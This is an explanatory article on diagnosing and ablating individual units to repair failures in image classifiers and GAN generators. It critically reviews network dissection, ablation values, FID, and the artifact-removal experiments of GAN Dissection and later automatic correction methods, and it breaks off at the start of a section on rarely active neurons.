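# Removing diagnosed units to repair image generators and classifiers

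## What does it mean to diagnose a unit and switch it off?

Neural networks that classify or generate images tend to repeat mistakes. A generator may draw the same kind of smear in picture after picture, and a classifier may miss cows that aren't standing on grass. Researchers can sometimes trace such a mistake to a few of the network's internal parts, called units. An obvious response is to switch those units off and leave the rest of the network unchanged, an operation known as ablation. The method comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage brain tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer, as Meyes, Lu and colleagues explain in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019).

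Researchers ablate a part to learn what it does. Ablation is attractive as a repair mainly because it doesn't require collecting new data or retraining the network. But a repair has to meet a higher standard than an experiment, since the repaired network must still do everything else it did before.

### Layers, channels and units

An image network is a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new block of numbers from the block produced by the layer before it. A convolutional layer does this by applying filters, which are small sets of weights, at every position of its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the weights. The channel's values for a given image form an activation map. A unit is one channel or, in a layer without grids, one neuron that outputs a single number.

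*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each a grid of 14 × 14 values. Unit 150 responded to airplanes, although nobody had labelled them in the training data. In a different photograph collection, a cut-off on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

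Units in a generator help produce an image, rather than respond to an existing one as they do in a classifier. The generator in the same study is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to produce images by competing against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. It turns 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256 pixel picture through 15 convolutional layers, so a unit in a middle layer is active before any image exists. When one of these units is active where a lamp shade will appear, it is part of the computation that draws the lamp shade.

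Ablating a classifier unit discards information the network has extracted from the image, while ablating a generator unit removes information used to draw part of the picture, and the later layers must still put something in that part's place. When Bau and colleagues removed units associated with trees from a generator of church scenes, it produced plausible walls and windows where the trees had been.

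### Network dissection

Diagnosing a unit means gathering evidence that links it to a failure. This usually begins with finding out what the unit responds to, for example by looking through the images that activate it most. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that measures how closely a unit's activations match a visual concept.

The method needs images in which someone has outlined concepts such as trees or lamps, pixel by pixel. For each image it takes the unit's activation map and enlarges it to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. It then applies a threshold. The original version keeps only the pixels above the level that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The result is a mask, a set of pixels where the unit is strongly active, and the method compares this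 mask with the outline of the concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_u(x)$ is the mask of unit $u$ on image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that belong to concept $c$, and the bars count pixels. Suppose a unit's mask covers 40 pixels of one photograph, a tree covers 60, and 30 pixels lie in both. The union is 70 pixels, so the score is 30/70, or 0.43. Now add a street scene with no trees in which the unit's mask covers 20 pixels. The union grows to 90 pixels, and the score falls to 30/90, or 0.33. Activity outside the concept therefore lowers a unit's score, whether or not the image contains the concept.

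A generator's pictures are new, so no human has outlined the objects in them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, therefore used a separate segmentation network to mark the objects. One unit in their dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, which is high for this method. The airplane unit in VGG-16 scored 0.09, and the 2017 version set the threshold for a detector at 0.04.

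*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls that cut-off surprisingly low and notes that it comes with no explanation. The original work reports that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. This is a fair defence for comparing networks. It helps less in judging whether unit 150 really detects airplanes, and the decision to remove a unit depends on such questions.

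Bau and colleagues found better evidence that single units are worth examining. They took a layer of 256 units and rotated it, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had apparently aligned some concepts with individual units, which gives ablation specific units to target.

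However, dissection can only find concepts on its list. In a living-room generator, one unit was consistently active on white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of the picture, but the method gave it no confident label because the segmentation network had no class for such bars. Artifacts, the visibly defective regions in generated images, pose the same problem. Defects such as smears are not object classes, so the artifact experiment in *GAN Dissection* relied on people looking at pictures.

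### What value should replace the unit's output?

Ablating a unit means fixing its output at one value, whatever the input, so that the output no longer carries information about the current image. The rest of the network runs unchanged. The fixed value is 0 in zero ablation and the unit's average output over some set of images in mean ablation.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing a unit's value can do harm. The first is deletion, in which the network loses whatever the unit had measured. The second is spoofing, in which later layers treat the replacement value as a real measurement and may then process the image as if it were a different one, or as a combination that never occurred in training.

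The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that relies on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the class. The standard example is grass behind cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a recognition system gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow on a pasture, but its labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and not cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that if most training cows stand on grassland, detecting grass is a successful way to find cows. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) points out that texture, colour and local image defects can mislead in the same way.

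Take a toy classifier with one unit for the shape of a cow and one for grass. Each outputs 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier computes

$$\text{cow score}=2\times\text{shape}+3\times\text{grass}$$

and answers "cow" when the score is above 2.5.

| Image | Original score | Grass unit fixed at 0 | Grass unit fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 5, correct | 2, missed | 3.5, correct |
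| Cow on a beach | 2, missed | 2, missed | 3.5, correct |
| Empty meadow | 3, false alarm | 0, correct | 1.5, correct |

The classifier does rely on grass, as diagnosed, and this causes both of its errors. But setting the grass unit to zero stops the classifier from recognising any cows. The unit outputs zero on a beach, so every photograph now gets the score it would have had without grass, and the classifier could never recognise a cow without grass. Fixing the unit at its average, here 0.5, adds the same 1.5 points to every image, so the decision depends on shape.

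The average succeeds here partly by luck. Any constant between 1/6 and 5/6 would have worked, but if 95 of every 100 training photographs contained grass, the average would be 0.95, the empty meadow would score 2.85, and the false alarm would return. The result therefore depends on which images go into the average. Zero ablation could also work in this example if the threshold were changed to suit the new scores. It removes the bad cue, and the scores 2, 2 and 0 still separate cows from the meadow, so lowering the threshold to 1 would classify all three images correctly.

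*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the general argument for mean ablation, which is that zero is an arbitrary value, whereas mean ablation removes what varies across inputs and keeps what is constant. But in the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing did less damage than using the mean. Li and Janson avoid the choice by searching for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original's. This suits their aim of measuring a component's importance. Repairing a model would require matching the correct labels instead, because some of the original predictions are the mistakes to be repaired.

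### How to tell whether it worked

Ablating any group of units changes a network's behaviour, so a change alone proves little. The usual safeguard is a random-unit control, which applies the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain that removing any set of components from a language model reduces its capacity, so removing even irrelevant ones should cause some loss of performance. They take the accuracy after removing a random set of the same size and type, subtract the accuracy after removing the chosen components, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a repair, except that the hoped-for change is an improvement.

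*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) shows why a comparison with random removal is useful. The experimenters ranked an image classifier's channels by how strongly each one concentrated on a cat's tail, then removed 70% of them. The probability of the correct class was 0.61 when they removed the most tail-focused channels first and 0.83 when they chose channels at random. Only the difference between these two probabilities is evidence about the ranking.

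Average accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier that relies on a spurious cue, because the cue matches the correct class in most test images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Papers still report both numbers, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning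 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does. An ablation study needs both because accuracy may rise on the rare group but fall on the others.

A generated picture has no correct answer to compare it with, so the standard measure for generators compares whole collections. It is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One passes real and generated images through Inception, an existing image classifier, and records the activity of a late layer. Each collection then has a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the features vary together. With the subscript $w$ for real images,

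$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

The score uses nothing else about the images, so it can give odd results. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted random noise until its mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they got a better FID (24.7) than a fresh set of real photographs (58.6). The best generators also beat real images on FID, although *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) notes that generated images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The number of images used also biases the estimate, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes this bias as substantial.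 A before-and-after comparison within one set-up avoids the sample-size problem if the number of images stays the same, but a person still has to confirm that the smear has gone.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"We found the unit behind the failure" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: the unit is active when the failure occurs, it contributes to the failure, or removing it repairs the model without unacceptable side effects.

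One observes a unit's activity by recording it on images with the failure and on images without it, and checking whether its activation map covers the defective region. The images without the failure are needed because a unit that is active everywhere will also be active on every smear. Even a perfect match establishes only an association. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an association is equally consistent with the unit causing the failure and with a common cause behind both. For example, if smears appear mostly in outdoor scenes, a sky unit will be active alongside them without causing them.

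Showing that the unit contributes requires an intervention. This is unusually clean in a generator, because the same random numbers can go through the network twice, once with the units on and once with them off. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from their church generator, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images. In the scene classifier, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% when four of the 512 units were removed. Testing whether units contribute to a failure requires the same comparison, using the failure rate instead of tree pixels, plus the random-unit control. The replacement value also matters, because spoofing can make a unit seem responsible when it isn't. A null result doesn't rule out a unit, since others may do the same job. For example, the kitchen generator often drew large windows while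 its window unit was inactive.

Comparing a unit with random units can be too easy a test. Li and Subramani found that removing the attention heads and larger blocks that mattered for one language task hurt performance on that task more than removing random ones did. But removing the components found for a different task often hurt it about as much, because the components were important to nearly every task. A unit like that would pass a test for contribution but would be a terrible candidate for removal, since removing it would damage much else.

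Removing units counts as a repair only if the failure becomes rarer on images that were not used to choose the units, and the model keeps its other abilities. Testing only the failing cases can be misleading. In a small network for handwritten digits, Meyes and colleagues found that removing one unit improved the recognition of fives by 5.7% but lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points.

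Good evidence of where a fact or error is located does not guarantee that intervening there will work, either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that, in language models, tests of where a fact resides explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in whether an edit succeeded, after accounting for the choice of layer. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) traced sign errors in mathematics to the late layers of five language models. The same kind of correction reversed 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in one model, but almost none in another model whose errors they had located just as well.

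There is no general rule for how much loss is acceptable. Losing a few points of average accuracy may be acceptable if it repairs a medical classifier that fails on one group of patients, but may not be worthwhile in a classifier that sorts a photo album. Experimenters can set the standard before they see the result. Agarwal and colleagues did this by freezing their pass criteria before scoring any held-out data, and 23 of their 29 checks passed.

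## How did GAN Dissection find and remove the units behind visual artifacts?

*GAN Dissection* is mostly about how generators represent objects such as trees and doors, but one short experiment dealt with failures. The generator sometimes produced images with obvious defects, and Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether a few units were responsible and whether setting those units to zero would remove the defects.

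The generator was a Progressive GAN, which starts training on tiny images and gains layers for finer detail as training goes on. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) introduced the design and trained a separate network for each of the 30 categories in LSUN, a large collection of photographs. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) label the faulty pictures as bedrooms in *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a short summary of the dissection work.

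Bau and colleagues searched for faulty units in layer4, the fourth convolutional layer. Each of its 512 units produces an 8 × 8 grid, and each value in the grid corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished picture. When they dissected every layer of a living-room generator, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, while layers 4 to 7 had many. From the tenth layer on, units matched materials, edges and colours. A layer4 unit can therefore correspond to a whole object, which makes the layer a sensible place to look for the source of a recurring smear. They report the artifact experiment for this layer only.

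### Choosing the units by eye

The experimenters generated 1,000 images and, for each of the 512 units, displayed the ten images that activated it most. They flagged a unit if its images showed noticeable artifacts. Finding 20 such units typically took about ten minutes, or just over a second for each of the 512 units. Inspection this quick can work only if the defects are obvious and most of a unit's ten images show the same kind.

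The ten images are the top 1% of the sample, and a unit may behave differently in the rest. In another test in the same paper, people looked at the 20 images that most activated unit 118 of the living-room generator and labelled it "sofa", but over 1,000 images the unit was mostly active on ceilings. Bau and colleagues found only five such cases among the 154 units that had both a consistent human label and a confident automatic one. Still, an artifact unit could have smears in all ten of its strongest images but help to draw curtains when moderately active.

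Inspection also provides no comparison with clean images, and the paper does not measure whether a second person would have flagged the same units. So at this stage the evidence showed only that high unit activity was associated with visible defects.

### The average causal effect, and why it wasn't used for artifacts

For objects, Bau and colleagues chose units by measuring what they do to the picture. They begin with a set of units $U$ and a location $P$ in the layer's grid, and make two edited versions of the image. In the ablated version $x_a$, the units are zero at that location. In the inserted version $x_i$, they have a high constant value, namely their average activity at places where the object is present. The average causal effect (ACE) of the units on an object class $c$ is

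$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c$ is 1 if a segmentation network finds the object at the location and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}$ is the average over the generator's random inputs $z$ and over locations. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of locations, switching on a set of units raises this to 35%, and switching them off lowers it to 5%. The difference is 0.30, and dividing it by the normal share of 0.10 gives an effect of 3. The division makes effects on rare and common objects comparable.

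The next problem is to find the set with the largest effect. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. The method instead gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1, collected in a vector $\alpha$, and intervenes partially. A weight of 0.3 reduces the unit's output by 30% in the ablated image and moves it 30% of the way to the high constant in the inserted one. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, then looks for

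$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_\alpha\left(-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\right)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each unit's starting weight is proportional to its IoU with the object, and the experimenters keep the 20 units with the largest final weights. They concentrate the search on locations where the object is already present or would appear if every unit in the layer took its high value. Most of the sky in a church scene can't be made to show a door, so it would contribute nothing to the search.

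Like dissection, this search failed for smears because the segmentation network had no class for them among its 336 object classes, 29 object parts and 25 materials. The network was also unreliable on badly distorted pictures. For example, it detected sky, ground and buildings in bedroom images from an older generator. Bau and colleagues therefore chose the artifact units by inspection.

This choice limits the causal claim. GAN Dissection defines units as causing an object if switching them on makes it appear and switching them off makes it disappear. For artifacts, it reports only the results of switching units off. The project page describes the mistakes as "triggered by specific sets of neurons", but showing that would require switching the units on in a clean bedroom image and checking whether a smear appears. A repair doesn't require this test, because removing the units only has to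 remove the smear.

### What happened when the units were set to zero

Bau and colleagues set all 20 flagged units to zero across the entire grid, in every image. To measure the effect, they generated 10,000 images in which the flagged units were highly active and compared them with 50,000 real photographs. The FID was 43.16 with the generator intact and 27.14 with the units removed, a reduction of 37%. Removing 20 random units gave an FID of 43.17.

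Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, also judged whether the edited picture looked more realistic than the original. The test used 1,000 images per method and collected 20,000 judgements. Workers favoured the edited picture 72.4% of the time when the flagged units were off and 49.9% when random units were off. If nobody could see an improvement, one would expect a result near 50%.

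Chance can't explain the preference for the repaired pictures, which was more than 22 percentage points above 50%. Even if all judgements of the same image agreed perfectly, leaving only 1,000 independent observations, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. Still, workers didn't favour the repair in over a quarter of the judgements. The preference score shows that the repaired pictures usually looked better, but it doesn't directly measure whether the artifacts were removed. The paper bases its claim that ablation successfully removed them on example pictures, and doesn't report how many pictures contained an artifact before and after the repair.

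The random-unit control rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units would improve these images. It is weaker evidence that the flagged units specifically cause artifacts, because it matches the number of units removed but not their activity. GAN Dissection picked test images in which the flagged units were highly active. Random units would mostly have been at ordinary levels, so zeroing them removed less activity. A stricter control would remove 20 units that are just as active in the test images, but for which the images that activate them most look normal. Repeating the random draw several times would also help, since the paper gives a single figure without a spread.

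### How much did the generator improve overall?

The drop in FID from 43.16 to 27.14 applies only to the 10,000 selected images, not to the generator's overall output. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) lists an FID of 8.34 for Progressive GAN on LSUN bedrooms, so even after the repair, the selected images' FID was more than three times the generator's usual score. Part of this gap may come from the number of images, since FID tends to be higher for smaller collections and the usual score is based on 50,000 images. Published scores also vary with the details of the computation. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023) recomputed the FID of one bedroom generator as 2.23, while the original paper had reported 1.52. That discrepancy is tiny compared with the difference between 8 and 43.

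Bau and colleagues report no FID on unselected images before or after the repair, so their remark that the change "beats state-of-the-art GANs" has little support. The remark is fair if it means that the edited network beat its unedited version on the images most likely to contain artifacts. To support a claim about generators in general, they would need an ordinary FID for the edited network to compare with the 8.34 of Progressive GAN or the 2.65 that *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) lists for its successor, StyleGAN.

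Testing on selected images made sense because a rare defect may barely affect the FID of the full output. Suppose the affected images make up 5% of the output, the other 95% match real photographs perfectly on average, and the affected images' score of 43 comes entirely from a difference in means. Over the full output, the mean is then off by only one-twentieth as much. FID squares that difference, so removing the defect completely would improve the overall score by only 43/400, or about 0.1 points. The real effect could be larger because the remaining images aren't perfect either.

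The ordinary score is still needed to check for damage, because the units are off in all images, including those that never had a smear. If the flagged units do something useful in the other 95% of images, a test on the worst images won't detect the loss.

Selecting images also makes the FID harder to interpret, because a collection chosen for high activity of certain units may contain too many pictures of one kind. If a flagged unit were active mainly on canopy beds, for example, the selected images would show far more canopy beds than the real photographs do, which would raise their FID even if every bed looked perfect. Removing the unit might then lower the FID by making the beds more ordinary, without repairing anything.

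The human judgements help here because workers compared two versions of one picture and didn't see how common canopy beds were in the collection. They clearly preferred the edited versions, which suggests that the lower FID at least partly reflects better pictures. It is unknown how much of the 16-point drop comes from removing artifacts and how much from undoing the selection.

### Did the rest of the picture stay the same?

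Bau and colleagues state that artifact-free pixels stay the same after ablation. They illustrate this with pairs of pictures but report no measurement.

The statement is probably not literally true. After layer4, the generator enlarges the grid in five steps and applies two convolutional layers at each new size. These layers combine neighbouring positions, so a change in one cell spreads. With the layer sizes listed in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, a change in one cell of the 8 × 8 grid can reach up to 62 pixels beyond its own 32 × 32 patch on each side. It can therefore affect up to 156 × 156 pixels, more than a third of a 256 × 256 picture.

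The ablation also changes every cell of the unit's grid, including those where the unit is inactive. This network's activation function shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size instead of cutting them off at zero, so an inactive unit may output a small negative number, which the ablation replaces with zero. Most of these changes are probably too small to see, since zeroing 20 random units made no difference to the workers' preferences and almost none to the FID.

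A simple, direct test would be to outline the artifacts in a few hundred pictures by hand, then compute the average pixel difference between the original and edited versions outside the outlines. Running the same comparison on clean pictures would also be useful, because any visible change there would be a side effect.

A preference test can miss such side effects. If ablation removed a smear and also a lamp beside it, a worker might well prefer the result, because a bedroom without a lamp is still realistic. Removing a small set of units can erase whole objects. Bau and colleagues erased most people, curtains and windows from conference-room scenes by removing 20 units, although tables and chairs were harder to erase.

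### Scoring each unit by the FID of its images

In the paper's supplement, Bau and colleagues score each unit instead of relying on a human inspector. They generate 200,000 images and, for each of the 512 units, select the 10,000 that activate it most. The unit's score is the FID between this subset and 50,000 real photographs. A high score means that the unit tends to be active in images whose statistics are far from those of real ones. They then remove the 20 units with the highest scores.

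Each subset is skewed, as described above, because it over-represents whatever the unit responds to. GAN Dissection acknowledges this but found that most units scored well and only a few stood out with bad scores. This is evidence that skew alone usually doesn't produce a very high FID, which makes the canopy-bed explanation of the main result less plausible but doesn't rule it out for particular units.

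The automatic list contained 10 of the 20 units that people had flagged. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one unit on average, so the score captures something that people also see. People had flagged the unit with the highest score, but they had also flagged units with good scores and missed some with bad scores.

The two procedures should disagree somewhat because they use different images. Inspection covers the ten images out of 1,000 that activate the unit most, or the top 1%, while the score covers the top 5%. If a unit produces a smear only at its very highest activity, a person will notice it, but thousands of normal pictures may dilute its effect on the FID. A small defect may also be obvious to a viewer but barely change the statistics. Conversely, a unit may get a bad score because its pictures are unusual as a group, even though none has a visible flaw.

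Bau and colleagues also used the score on the older bedroom generator that had confused the segmentation network. They ignored all units with an FID of 55 or more before matching units to objects, and the implausible labels such as "sky" and "building" disappeared. They note that a suitable threshold depends on the data. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) addressed the problem of finding artifact units without human help.

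### Two different lists, almost the same repair

Removing the 20 units with the worst scores brought the FID to 27.6, almost as low as removing the hand-picked ones did. Removing all 30 units that appear on either list brought it to 26.1.

| Units set to zero | FID | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen by inspection | 27.14 | 16.0 |
| 20 with the highest per-unit FID | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| All 30 units on either list | 26.1 | 17.1 |

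The automatic list achieved 97% of the hand-picked list's improvement, though the two lists shared only half their units. Its true performance may be slightly better. The paper's table gives the same starting value, 43.16, for every method, which suggests that all of them were tested on images selected for the hand-picked units. That selection did not take into account ten of the automatically chosen units.

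The automatic method chooses units by FID, and the paper also uses FID to evaluate the result, so any flaw that FID doesn't detect would be missed in both the selection and the evaluation. Human judgements provide a separate check on the hand-picked units. For the automatic list, the only other evidence is some example pictures, and for the combined list the paper reports only FID.

The two lists may give similar results because the ten units they share account for most of the improvement. We can roughly estimate their contribution by assuming that the improvements from different units add up. Adding the ten units found only by the score to the hand-picked list improves the FID by about 1.0, and adding the ten found only by people to the automatic list improves it by 1.5. That leaves about 14.5 of the combined list's 17.1-point improvement for the ten shared units. If this is right, half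 of each list contributed very little to the repair.

But the improvements from removing different units may not be additive. Several units could contribute to the same smear, and weakening any large enough group of them could make it disappear. In that case, removing either the ten units found only by people or the ten found only by the score could help a lot if the other ten were left on, but add little once they were off. The small extra gain from removing all 30 fits this explanation just as well.

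Removing only the ten shared units would help decide between the two. If the FID fell to about 28.6, as the calculation predicts, the shared units would be enough for most of the repair. If it stayed much higher, the unshared units in both lists would have to contribute substantially to the repair. Bau and colleagues don't report this test.

Under either explanation, the results don't show that 20 particular units cause the artifacts. The number 20 was a choice, and being on one of the lists is weak evidence that a unit matters. An imperfect list worked about as well as one made by hand, so a repair can take little manual work. The imperfections matter more if the units also do useful work, because removing each unnecessary unit could then do damage with little benefit.

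## Can artifact units be found automatically, and does removing them help in other GANs?

Bau and colleagues tested their artifact repair on a bedroom generator, and their automatic score agreed with human inspectors on only half of the units. A group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology later published three methods for finding the causes of artifacts and tried them on generators of faces, churches, cats and other subjects. The first method appeared in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, by Tousi, Jeong and colleagues.

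Tousi and colleagues labelled pictures from three Progressive GANs and counted 38.7% of the faces, 16.8% of the churches and 40.9% of the bedrooms as artifacts. Their broad definition included smears and stains, but also bedrooms without a bed and hair that merged with the background.

The discriminator, the network that a GAN's generator competes with during training, couldn't pick out the faulty pictures because its scores for normal and faulty ones overlapped too much. A bad per-unit FID score didn't always indicate a faulty unit, either. Unit 134 of the church generator had the fifth-worst score among the 512 units in its layer, yet the pictures that activated it most looked natural.

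### Using a classifier to locate defects

Tousi and colleagues labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or artifact. They then added one new layer on top of an existing image classifier, ResNet-18, and trained only that layer to sort images into three classes: artifact, normal and real photograph.

The labels show which images are faulty, but not where the defects are. To locate them, the experimenters used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for a class depends on each channel of a late convolutional layer, then adds up the channels' activation maps, weighted by that dependence. The regions that most supported the "artifact" class became the mask of the defect. With this method, people don't have to outline defects by hand, but the mask shows the regions that influenced the classifier,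 which may not be the defect itself.

Each unit then gets a defective score, which measures how well its activity overlaps with the masks:

$$\mathrm{DS}_u=\frac{1}{|X_a|}\sum_{x\in X_a}\frac{|A_u(x)\cap L_a(x)|}{|A_u(x)\cup L_a(x)|}$$

Here $X_a$ is the set of artifact images, $L_a(x)$ is the Grad-CAM mask for image $x$, and $A_u(x)$ is the set of pixels where unit $u$ is strongly active, using the same 0.5% threshold as network dissection. The average covers only artifact images, so activity on normal images lowers a unit's score only indirectly, by using up part of that 0.5%.

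In a first test, Tousi and colleagues zeroed the 20 highest-scoring units in layer 6. This removed a shadow from a church picture more convincingly than the per-unit FID method did. Neither method could repair a hole in a church wall or a picture with a faulty texture.

The texture error shows why a short list may fail. Several units in the layer produced the same kind of defect, and neither list of 20 contained all the units involved. The error disappeared when the experimenters zeroed 15 texture units they had picked by hand. This suggests the automatic ranking was at fault, though the evidence is a single example.

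Removing more units would catch more of the ones that cause artifacts, but it also does more damage. In one church picture, a stain in the corner shrank as the experimenters ablated more units, but the trees and the church deteriorated. FID also rose steeply as they removed more units from the layer.

### Weakening units over several layers

Tousi and colleagues responded with sequential correction, which weakens many units instead of silencing a few. It starts at the first convolutional layer, scales down the units with the highest defective scores, passes the result to the next layer and repeats the process there. Each selected unit's output $h_u$ becomes

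$$h_u\leftarrow\lambda(1-\mathrm{DS}_u)\,h_u$$

with the scores first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The experimenters set $\lambda$ to 0.9, corrected layers 1 to 6 and selected 20% of the units in each. A selected unit with a rescaled score of 0.5 therefore keeps 45% of its output, and one with a score of 1 falls silent. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 would turn the method into zero ablation. In a layer of 512 units, 20% is about 102, so the method adjusts roughly 600 units in total, compared with 20 in GAN Dissection.

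The experimenters chose these settings by trial. Correcting 20% of the units gave the best FID on faces, and continuing the correction to layer 9 or 12 made FID much worse. All the correction experiments used the same 1,000 artifact images for each generator, so the final test wasn't independent of the tuning.

The table gives the FID for each method, computed from 1,000 generated images and 1,000 real ones. The scores can be compared with each other but not with published scores, because the samples are so small.

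| Images | Churches | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact images, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst per-unit FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective score removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, uncorrected | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

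The last row is a useful target, since a perfect repair would make artifact images about as good as normal ones. Sequential correction closed 94% of the gap between artifact and normal images for churches and 64% for bedrooms, but only 23% for faces.

The per-unit FID method from GAN Dissection improved images of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, raising their FID from 36.16 to 44.37. Removing random units did less harm. This may be because the method's samples are skewed, so a unit can get a bad score merely because it produces something unusual.

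Removing units by defective score did better than random removal on all three generators, which supports the score. The random control is weaker evidence for sequential correction, because the paper doesn't describe a control that weakens 20% of randomly chosen units in each of six layers. The paper also doesn't state how many units the random control removed. Random removal worsened the FID by about 6 points each time, much more than in GAN Dissection, where removing 20 random units left the FID almost unchanged.

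### Did people see a repair?

The correction improved most images, but about half still had a visible defect. Raters relabelled 500 corrected images from each generator as normal or artifact, and called 53.0% of the faces, 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms normal. They judged that 96.0%, 86.1% and 95.5%, respectively, had improved.

The true repair rate may be lower, because the paper reports no relabelling of the uncorrected images, and some of them would probably have been labelled normal the second time too. These labels are partly subjective, and the share of bedrooms labelled normal had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points across raters.

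The two measures differ most on faces, where raters saw improvement in nearly every picture but FID barely changed. Small defects may be obvious to people but have little effect on FID. Or the correction may have removed real detail along with the defects, which would make individual pictures look cleaner but the collection less like real photographs.

Some of the examples fit this second explanation. In several faces with a faulty background, the correction removed the person's glasses or sunglasses. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned undesirable features. If the classifier treated glasses as a sign of an artifact, the diagnosis would rest on a spurious cue. In other examples, the correction removed an unclear pattern from a church door but also changed the church's structure, and it removed stains from a face but also turned the face to a different angle and made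 the hair blond.

The paper also shows examples of normal images that hardly change under the correction. Although 1,000 normal images were collected for each generator, the paper doesn't report their FID after correction, so the average damage to good images is unknown.

One variant weakens units only inside the Grad-CAM mask, which leaves the rest of the picture mostly unchanged. But it needs a mask for every new picture, so the classifier has to run alongside the generator.

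### Newer generators

Removing units helped only slightly in newer generators. StyleGAN2 adjusts its filters for every image, which makes it hard to make a single list of faulty units. Tousi and colleagues therefore scored the units separately for each image, using the classifier they had trained on Progressive GAN faces. On 100 artifact images from StyleGAN2, FID fell from 117.91 to 113.08, or 4%. On U-net GAN, a variant of BigGAN, it fell from 145.15 to 143.85, or less than 1%.

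These numbers are not enough to determine whether the method works on these two generators. FID normally uses 2,048 features, and 100 images are far too few to estimate how so many features vary together. The example pictures show some repaired faces, but the paper gives no human ratings for either generator.

### Zeroing what is rarely active

In *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) suspect that a generator uses its frequently active parts for features most pictures share, such as the basic shape of a face, and its rarely active parts for unusual details, which it draws less reliably.

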